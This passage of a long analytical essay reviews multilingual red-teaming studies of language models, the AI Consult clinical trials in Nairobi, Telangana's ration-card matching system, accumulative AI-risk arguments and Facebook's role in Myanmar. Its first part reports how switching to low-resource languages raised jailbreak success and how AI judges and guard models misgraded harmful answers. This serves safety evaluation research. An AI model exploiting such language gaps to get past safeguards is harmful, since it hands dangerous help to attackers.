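Poor comprehension can make a model look safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three openly available models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101) refused many harmful requests in English but none in Yoruba, and the refusal rate of GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, fell by 46 percentage points. But when a model gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, it was often because it hadn't understood the questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests and resisted them in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin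 as well as in English, so better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale, using a test in ten African languages with about 2,000 requests in each, half of them harmful. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. When models failed to help with a harmful request, it was often because their answers were too garbled to use, which the researchers call "incidental non-assistance". A more capable model could give a usable answer to the same request without being any less willing to refuse.

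### The joint test by safety institutes

Governments have run one sizeable test of their own. Singapore's AI safety institute ran it with help from official bodies in Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain, France and the European Union. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, on 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

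The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They turned about 700 English prompts into over 6,000 translations, which native speakers checked. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which here meant attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. An AI judge and then people graded the answers, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

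On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Scores in other languages were within roughly 10–15% of the English ones, a much smaller gap than Shen and colleagues found with GPT-4, and the differences did not closely match how much data each language had. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, only about half the answers from at least one model were acceptable, and the same was true in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of digital text. Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. The choice of model could matter more than the language, since the two were up to 31 points apart in Kiswahili.

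The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A common reason was that the judge counted an answer as safe because it opened with a warning, even though the model then gave harmful information. The same error could affect any study that relies on an AI judge in a less familiar language.

Vij and colleagues treat the results as only indicative because they come from a single run and few annotators. An acceptable answer had to be both safe and relevant, so the score doesn't distinguish unsafe answers from irrelevant ones. None of the five categories covered biological or chemical weapons. The network has since tested AI agents in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), again using English tests translated into eight other languages.

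### Has the gap narrowed?

The best evidence on newer models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put MultiJail's requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. They varied how much randomness each model used, which gave them 61 configurations. They ran every request ten times and collected 1.9 million responses.

| Model family | Rate of harmful answers, all ten languages |
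|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% |

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek, were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. Grok gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali probably does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. With a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were less safe in English. GPT models were still less safe in the low-resource languages, and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

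Averages like these can hide individual requests that get through in one language only. To find them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing that separates the ability of the pupil from the difficulty of the question:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the AI model's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every request, and τ is the difficulty it adds to this particular one. α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

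A large τ means that a request is unusually hard to handle safely in one language, even after accounting for the model and the language's overall difficulty. By this measure, 44% of the requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases were concentrated among requests about theft, property crime and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, though bad translations produced some of the most extreme values.

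For direct requests in these ten languages, the gap has probably narrowed a good deal in models from these five developers. "Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models", the 2024 paper that introduced MultiJail, reported that models were about three times as vulnerable in low-resource languages. Two years later, many models showed no such pattern on the same requests, although the conditions were not identical. Some of the relative narrowing, however, comes from Grok being unsafe in English, which is not an improvement in safety.

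This finding shouldn't be extended to AI in general, because many of the models that Zhang and colleagues name are small, cheap versions, and developers have released stronger ones since. The only open-weight models Zhang and colleagues tested were DeepSeek's. Azime and colleagues tested guard models, which are specialised safety filters, in African languages. Nearly half of them scored 53.1% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, where guessing would score about 50%. General-purpose models did better, but neither kind reached 60% at identifying the right way to respond. Azime and colleagues then trained their own small guard models on the new data, and these performed about as well as models up to thirty times larger.

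### Who could exploit it

Because an attacker can choose the language, a shared weakness should be judged by the failure rate in the worst language that the model still understands, not by the average. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with an older test of ten languages. ChatGPT had a better average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but scored lower in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69 and scored 18 in Bengali. Switching languages takes no special skill. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded less than 1% of the time in English and nearly 80% of the time when the researchers drew on several low-resource languages.

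Success in such experiments means only that the model complied, which falls well short of helping anyone cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes this distinction for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for serious cyberattacks. It recommends measuring "uplift", which is how much further the user gets with the model than with the other resources available. A wrong or vague answer provides no uplift. In the medical translation study, technical terms and descriptions of procedures were among the things that translation handled worst, and dangerous technical instructions consist almost entirely of these. An attacker who cannot read Tigrinya would have trouble spotting the errors.

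A model's poor grasp of a language limits misuse most in languages like Tigrinya, where models are weakest. It hardly limits misuse in Japanese, Korean or a mixture of Hindi and English, because models understand all of these well, and researchers have found weaker safeguards in each. The most useful gaps for an attacker may therefore lie outside the languages with the least data.

If a model gives a harmful answer, a filter around it could still catch it. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the model, its filters or both, and advises developers to test them separately. If the model and the filter both learned mainly from English, they may fail on the same request. Developers could instead translate everything into English before checking it. Lucas and colleagues object that this is slow and expensive, and that it loses the cultural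 context needed to recognise harm. That loss matters for a caste slur, but much less for weapons instructions, which Lucas and colleagues class as harmful everywhere and whose danger has little to do with culture.

For open-weight models, the language gap adds little to global risk because anyone determined can remove the safeguards in any language. The gap still matters to ordinary users, who rely on whatever safeguards the developer provided. It therefore affects global risk mainly through capable closed models with strong English safeguards, and for some of those the gap is now small on direct requests.

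That is reassuring about the kinds of crime in MultiJail, but there is hardly any public evidence either way for mass-casualty weapons, because evaluations for those risks are overwhelmingly in English. The Frontier Model Forum says extending them to other languages is hard because each new language needs people who are both fluent in it and expert in the weapon or attack concerned, and because export controls restrict who may see the material. Developers also keep improving their models' command of smaller languages. Where a model now gives garbled answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them, this improvement will make the answers usable unless developers add safety training in those languages at the same time.

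## Clinics in Nairobi and food rations in Telangana

Orembo argues that harm depends on the institutions around a model. If weak institutions can make a well-tested model harmful, good ones should be able to get useful results from an imperfect model. AI Consult, an advisory tool for clinicians in Nairobi, is a test of whether good institutions can do this. Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana used to judge who could receive subsidised food, is a test of whether weak institutions can make a model harmful.

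### A second opinion at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. The officers treat conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a tool that checks a clinical officer's notes during the visit. Penda built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, adding instructions about Kenyan treatment guidelines and local diseases. An earlier version ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically. Whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moved on, the software sent the record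 so far to GPT-4o, which returned a colour and an explanation. Green appeared as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on, though the clinician could still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda needed several attempts to make the tool interrupt at the right moment. At first the check ran when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early red alerts also flagged gaps in the patient's history that a busy clinic would never fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold for history but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

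Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently, which let the researchers see what alerts those clinicians would have received. After some clinicians left, 57 remained with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups contain 20,589 and 18,990, which makes 39,579. Their count of exclusions also leads to the lower number, so the reported total is probably an error, though it doesn't affect the results.

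A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on several aspects of care, and a 1 or a 2 counted as an error. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). They also made 31.8% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

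These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Working back from those figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, then, roughly half the patients whose clinicians had the tool still received treatment with a meaningful error in it. A green tick was no guarantee either, since the doctors found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the tool's last word on treatment was green. Clinicians who learn to trust the tick could miss these. (The standard itself is shaky. When two doctors read the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would produce.)

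The results from the month before March are more relevant to Orembo's argument. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were 6.4% and 4.3%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as their colleagues, who couldn't see them. Penda responded by appointing enthusiastic clinicians to coach the others and by showing everyone how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The underlying model didn't change, so the way Penda managed its staff probably made a large difference. But Penda had also sped up the tool after finding in the first month that it was too slow in real clinics, so the improvement can't all be credited to coaching.

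OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who did the grading. Seven of the eighteen authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. Random assignment and blind grading limit how far these interests could have biased the result, but an independent study was still desirable.

### Whether patients got better

Korom and colleagues could not show that fewer errors made patients healthier. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The doctors on the panel graded care by reading notes and never met the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so part of the improvement may be a fuller record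 of the same care.

A later trial looked at patients directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers across all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the clinician was in.

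Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, which calls for some extra caution, but it is still right to adjust because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw percentages are misleading. But NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted figure as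 a 23% decrease in treatment failures, and readers would not guess from this that the group with the tool had more failures before adjustment.

Part of the problem is that treatment seldom fails in primary care, at least within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at the health non-profit PATH, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's findings on the quality of notes were consistent with the earlier study's. The odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. Patients whose clinicians had the tool also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents to run.

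The Gates Foundation funded this trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis, and two authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial is more independent than the first study, but it still covers only one well-run private network. The University of Birmingham headlined its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which is accurate but leaves out the main outcome.

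An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Clinicians' freedom to overrule the tool protects patients from bad advice, but in these clinics it also meant that patients missed out on much of the good advice.

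One death in the first study shows how this can matter. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. In those early weeks, red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

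### Matching names in Telangana

Unlike a chatbot, Samagra Vedika combines different government departments' records about a person into a single profile. Officials call this profile a "golden record", according to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists. South First reported that the records include electricity and water connections, ownership of houses and land, and old-age pensions. Telangana used the profiles to find households it considered too well off for a ration card, which entitles the holder to subsidised food.

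This kind of system can exclude an eligible family in several ways. When two databases do not share a reliable identity number, the software uses names, addresses and similar details to match entries that seem to belong to the same person. Strict matching misses real links because clerks spell names differently, while loose matching links the records of different people. Bismillah Bee, a poor widow, lost her entitlement because the system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

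A correct match can also lead to a wrong decision if the record is wrong. The Reporters' Collective describes a living man whose pension the state stopped after recording him as dead. Even accurate data may be a poor guide to poverty. For example, a driver might own a car because it is his only source of income.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior Telangana official, defended the system to South First, saying the algorithm had raised efficiency in filtering out spurious applications from 84% to "up to 95 percent". Even if that is right, the figure doesn't measure how many genuine applicants the system turns away. Suppose 100,000 households hold cards and 5,000 of them do not qualify. A system that catches 95% of the ineligible households removes 4,750. If it also wrongly flags just 2% of the eligible ones, it removes another 1,900, so 29% of all the cancellations are mistakes. Every number here except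 the 95% is invented, but whenever most of the people a system screens are eligible, a small error rate among them can produce a large share of the rejections.

### How many cancellations were wrong

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center's investigation. The Caravan reports the same number of cancellations, 1,861,171 since 2014, citing an affidavit by the state's civil supplies department. Deccan Herald puts the number at 2.1 million.

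Not all of these cancellations can be attributed to Samagra Vedika. The Caravan connects them with a search for duplicates, which the state carried out after adding numbers from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to its ration database. Cancelling a second card in the same name is different from deciding that a family is too rich, though either can go wrong. The 1.86 million therefore includes an unknown number of correct cancellations and an unknown number that had nothing to do with the wealth profiles.

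An activist challenged the cancellations, but the state's High Court dismissed the case in what the Supreme Court later called a "cryptic order". On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) directed Telangana to verify all the cancelled cards in the field. It noted the complaint that the state had given card holders no opportunity to be heard. Deccan Herald reports that the judges also told officials to deal quickly with any card holder's objection. It also reports that the judges had heard that the cancellations were based on 17 parameters.

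The Reporters' Collective says that Telangana wrongly denied food to over 15,000 people. Ranjan said that the press had found only one genuine applicant whom the system excluded, and that officials check such cases personally. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the investigators' figure is more believable because Ranjan was defending his own department's work.

The error rate depends on how many cases were rechecked. With 15,000 mistakes, it would be 0.8% if officials had visited all 1.86 million households and 7.5% if they had visited 200,000. These rates are approximate because a card can cover several people, so a count of people is not quite a count of cards. The 0.8% is best read as a minimum, because mistakes that nobody rechecks aren't counted.

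Even a precise error rate from a recheck might not hold for the cards that were not rechecked. People who contest a cancellation are probably more likely to be eligible than those who do not, which would make the rate too high. But the poorest families may be the least able to contest one, and some will have moved or died in the years since they lost their cards, which would make it too low. A visit in 2022 also cannot settle whether a family was poor in 2016. Finally, officials were checking their own department's decisions. In Bee's case, according to The Reporters' Collective, they accepted that the system had made an error and then gave a different reason for refusing her.

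### What surrounded each system

AI Consult adds advice to care a patient is already receiving, while Samagra Vedika helps the state decide whether to withdraw food rations. The two systems also use different technology. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of institutions, but it can show where each system's errors were likely to be caught.

The most important difference is what happened when nobody acted. If AI Consult gave bad advice and the clinician ignored it, the patient got ordinary care. When Telangana cancelled a ration card, the family went without subsidised food until an official reversed the decision, and the family had to prove it was entitled to the food. Bee had been waiting for over seven years by the time The Reporters' Collective wrote about her.

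On paper, people could overrule both systems. Clinicians in Nairobi deferred to the software too little, at least according to the expert panel, and officials in Bee's case deferred to it too much. Both systems would have satisfied the common AI policy demand that a human have the last word, and that rule would not have helped Bee. The human's incentives seem to matter more. Telangana took pride in the subsidy it had saved, and a wrongful cancellation saves as much as a rightful one. Penda ranked clinicians by how often they left red alerts unresolved, which pushed them to obey the tool. That is sensible while nine in ten alerts are sound, but it would become dangerous if a new version of the model were worse.

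Penda's patients did not have strong formal protections either. For the first study, the ethics committee required no consent beyond Penda's general form, and patients never saw the tool's output. Agweyu and colleagues did tell patients about the AI. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the product fell outside its remit. For protection, patients relied mainly on the clinician, on Penda's internal safety reports, which any member of staff could file, and on close monitoring by researchers, who leave when a study ends.

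Card holders in Telangana could go to court, but the Supreme Court did not act until eight years after the cancellations began. Its ruling did not end record matching, and South First reported that the state was using the same technology to decide on new ration cards.

Orembo is right that a test of the model alone would have missed most of what mattered. GPT-4o's advice was about as good in February 2025 as in March, but the results were quite different. No safety institute would have tested Samagra Vedika, because it is not a frontier model and has no dangerous capabilities. But the cases do not fit her argument about national institutions very well. The bad outcome was in India, which has an assertive Supreme Court and investigative journalists who found the errors, while the good one was in Kenya, where the regulator had stepped aside. At least in these two cases, the competence and motives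 of the organisation running the system explain more than the country does. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* raises a fair question about whether people are being honest about how far AI in African clinics still has to go, since few clinics have Penda's digital records or its staff to coach clinicians.

### Can harms like these add up to a catastrophe?

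Even 1.86 million cancellations, most of which may have been justified, do not amount to a catastrophic risk. They could belong in an analysis of catastrophic risk only if such harms can combine into something larger. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has made the most developed argument that they can.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In the "decisive" route, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that societies depend on, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Drawing on systems analysis, Kasirzadeh describes how a small failure spreads through linked economic, political and military systems, grows through feedback, and eventually pushes the whole past a threshold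 beyond which it does not recover.

In her illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals exploit household devices, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems profile people unfairly with little accountability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments or the news cannot cooperate on a response, and riots and regional wars follow.

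Samagra Vedika would fit into this story under surveillance, loss of trust and violation of rights. Kasirzadeh uses neither Telangana nor Kenya as an example, and she does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. She objects that researchers who study social harms and those who study extinction work separately, so nobody is looking for the connections. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

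*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, cites her hypothesis and develops a related one, that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions will need human participation less and slowly stop serving human interests. The Telangana case faintly resembles this, since officials there believed a database over the woman in front of them. But they were carrying out a policy that human politicians had chosen and could reverse.

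Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gases, whose individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. But all carbon dioxide enters the same atmosphere, where scientists can measure its concentration and estimate its effect on temperature. A cancelled ration card in Hyderabad and a missed diagnosis somewhere else don't add to any such shared total. An official can also restore a card, although not the meals a family has already missed. And if small harms accumulate, small benefits presumably do too. A tool that helps clinical officers make fewer mistakes should make a health system slightly more resilient, so counting only the harms will overstate the danger.

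She anticipates two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good explanation of why harm can now spread faster and farther, but it applies only to harms that can cross borders. The pandemic also gives weak support to a claim about unrecoverable collapse, since the world recovered from it.

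The second objection is that the model is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring would reveal when a system is nearing a threshold. But she acknowledges in her notes that setting the thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper, and that models of the feedback still have to be built and validated against data. Until then, a monitoring body would not know which readings indicate danger. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper published in October 2026, makes a narrower claim about repeated daily use of AI and has the same limitation. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system follows this course.

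Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says the societies they describe slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real ones argue, organise and push back. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries, though nobody in her scenario does much to bring one about. An activist, a court and several journalists in Telangana did more, but they were slow and the state went on using the technology, so the episode only partly supports either side. Jedlička also thinks resistance to AI could itself produce serious conflict.

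The strongest reply to Kasirzadeh is that no one has measured a path from cases like these to a global catastrophe. For Telangana, such a path would need at least four steps: wrongful exclusions reduce people's trust in the state, the loss of trust changes how they behave in an emergency, their behaviour makes the emergency much worse, and the damage spreads abroad. Each step is conceivable, but the evidence about Samagra Vedika does not cover even the first. If each had a one in ten chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the steps may not be independent, but a sequence of events can be very unlikely even when each step seems likely.

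AI Consult could also create global risk more directly, without a chain of eroding trust. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. If thousands of clinics came to rely on one company's model, a faulty update could give all of them the same bad advice in the same week. Clinicians ignore a fifth of the red alerts, and most illnesses in primary care get better anyway, which would reduce the harm. This too is speculation, but a developer can test for such faults before releasing an update.

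Harms like Bee's should therefore count fully in any total of AI's effects on people, but for now they should add nothing to an estimate of the chance of global catastrophe. To learn whether that should change, researchers could test the first two links of the chain at modest cost. Parasa, in a fact-check for the company Logically, cites a local newspaper's count of 95,040 deleted cards in the Medchal district alone. With similar counts for every district, researchers could compare districts that lost many cards with those that lost few, and see whether people in the first group were later more likely to avoid public clinics or ignore official warnings.

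## Facebook in Myanmar

Kasirzadeh's path from scattered harms to catastrophe is hypothetical, but Facebook's neglect of Myanmar, a poor country, coincided with mass killing. In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacre, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in northern Rakhine State. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). In the years before, Facebook had become the main source of news for much of the country, and soldiers, monks and ordinary users had filled it with abuse of the Rohingya.

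Facebook's ranking algorithms selected which posts people in Myanmar saw and in what order, but the software didn't write any of them. Because this isn't a case of generative AI, any lesson for chatbots is an analogy.

### Online through Facebook

A SIM card in Myanmar cost hundreds of dollars under the state telecoms monopoly. In 2014 two foreign operators entered the market and sold SIM cards for about $1.50. Millions of people who had never used a computer bought smartphones, and phone shops often set up Facebook accounts for them. By 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in a country of just over 50 million.

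In July 2014, a false rape accusation against a Muslim teashop owner in Mandalay spread on Facebook with help from Wirathu, a nationalist monk. Two people died in the riots that followed, and the government temporarily blocked the site.

Facebook's feed ranked posts by how likely each user was to react to them. In simplified form, a post's score was

the sum over all actions of *w* × *p*,

where *p* is the predicted chance that the user takes a given action (a like, a comment, an angry face) and *w* is the weight Facebook gave that action. From 2017 an emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like, as Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021 from leaked documents. Suppose 5% of readers would like a post about a school opening, while 2% would like a post about a Muslim plot and another 3% would give it an angry face. Equal numbers react to each, but the first scores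 0.05 and the second 0.17. The real formula had many more terms. Still, a system of this kind favours posts that provoke people, whether or not anybody at the company wants that.

Facebook had very little moderation in Burmese to catch the harmful posts its ranking spread. Stecklow's 2018 investigation for Reuters found that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. According to Taipei Times (2021), Reuters also found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on the site, including posts that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs and maggots. Facebook's translation software mistranslated a Burmese call to kill every Muslim in the country as a remark about not having a rainbow.

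Part of the difficulty was technical. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that stores Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. Text written for one looks scrambled in the other, and software trained on one handles the other poorly. Keyword filtering also removed harmless posts. In 2017 Facebook banned "kalar", a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, and took down posts about a kind of lentil whose Burmese name contains the word.

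By Facebook's own count, its systems found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017 before a user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, after it had hired about 100 Burmese speakers and improved its software, the figure was 63%. Both percentages exclude hate speech that Facebook never removed, so they are weak evidence of how much remained. But the rapid improvement suggests that much of the earlier failure came from a lack of effort, since neither the language nor the technology changed much in those nine months.

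Facebook had been warned about the dangers of its platform in Myanmar. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at its California headquarters that the platform risked playing the same role as radio had in Rwanda's genocide. Civil society groups monitored social media extensively between 2015 and 2020, documented hate speech and raised alerts, according to Human Rights Myanmar.

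One of those alerts concerned private messages sent in September 2017. According to CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, an entry in a legal database, military intelligence sent rumours to both Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later told an interviewer that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and reported them to Facebook. By then, they wrote, the rumours had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents.

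### Three investigations

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar published its report in September 2018, after 875 in-depth interviews with victims and witnesses. The investigators called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. They judged the company's response slow and ineffective. They had themselves reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly helping the mission, and commenters had written that he should die. All four times they reported it, Facebook replied that the post didn't break its rules. The post came down weeks later, with help from a contact inside the company.

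The investigators were more careful about cause than many people who cite them. The Taipei Times reports that they said Facebook had played a key role in spreading the hate speech that fuelled the violence. Marzuki Darusman, who led the mission, had gone further in March 2018, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role". But in their written report, the investigators called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real violence, and regretted that Facebook could not give them country-level data on the spread of hate speech.

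Facebook commissioned the second investigation from BSR, a consultancy, which spoke to about 60 people during two visits to Myanmar. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". The admission is valuable because Facebook had the most to lose by making it. But BSR did not try to estimate how much violence would have happened without Facebook, and most of its recommendations concerned future risks, such as the 2020 election.

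Amnesty International went furthest, arguing in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook had amplified hatred of the Rohingya as well as hosting it, and so had contributed substantially to the abuses they suffered. The report drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked in 2021. According to one of them, more than 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu came from "chaining", in which Facebook plays or suggests another video after the one a user chose, so most viewers had not looked for him.

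That is direct evidence that Facebook's recommendations promoted hateful material to people in Myanmar, but it dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. Much of Amnesty's other internal evidence concerns Facebook's systems in general or in other countries. The evidence makes it very likely that Facebook amplified such material in 2017, since the basic design was the same. It does not show by how much, and even an accurate count of views would not show what the viewers went on to do.

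### What the army did

The army did not need Facebook to persecute the Rohingya. Military operations drove more than 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978, and again in 1991–92. Violence in Rakhine in 2012 displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access. In 2017, soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing, and there is no reason to think they needed Facebook to know whom to attack.

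The army also produced much of the propaganda. Modok, in *Role of Social Media in Inciting the Genocidal Acts*, cites a 2018 New York Times report that about 700 people worked on the military's secret Facebook operation. Some of the military's pages posed as fan pages for pop stars and other celebrities until they had gathered an audience. Modok also notes that Facebook's part in causing the genocide is still debated.

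Facebook could still have made matters worse. Some civilians took part in the attacks, and months of posts about a Muslim threat may have made them readier to join in. The posts may also have weakened opposition to the campaign within Myanmar. The Taipei Times notes that the crackdown caused little outcry among the Buddhist majority, but attributes this to a widespread belief that the Rohingya were illegal immigrants. That belief is much older than Facebook. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either. Facebook seems to have contributed to a genocide that the military planned and carried out, and that might well have happened without it.

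### The ruling in The Hague

In November 2019 The Gambia, which had no direct connection to the events, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court. Its lawyers emphasized Facebook at the hearings in January 2026. They described fake accounts, hundreds of military operatives and an audience of millions (Maryknoll Magazine, *International Court*, 2026). They also cited a video from August 2017 in which, they said, a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence (Johnson, *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears*, UN News, 2026).

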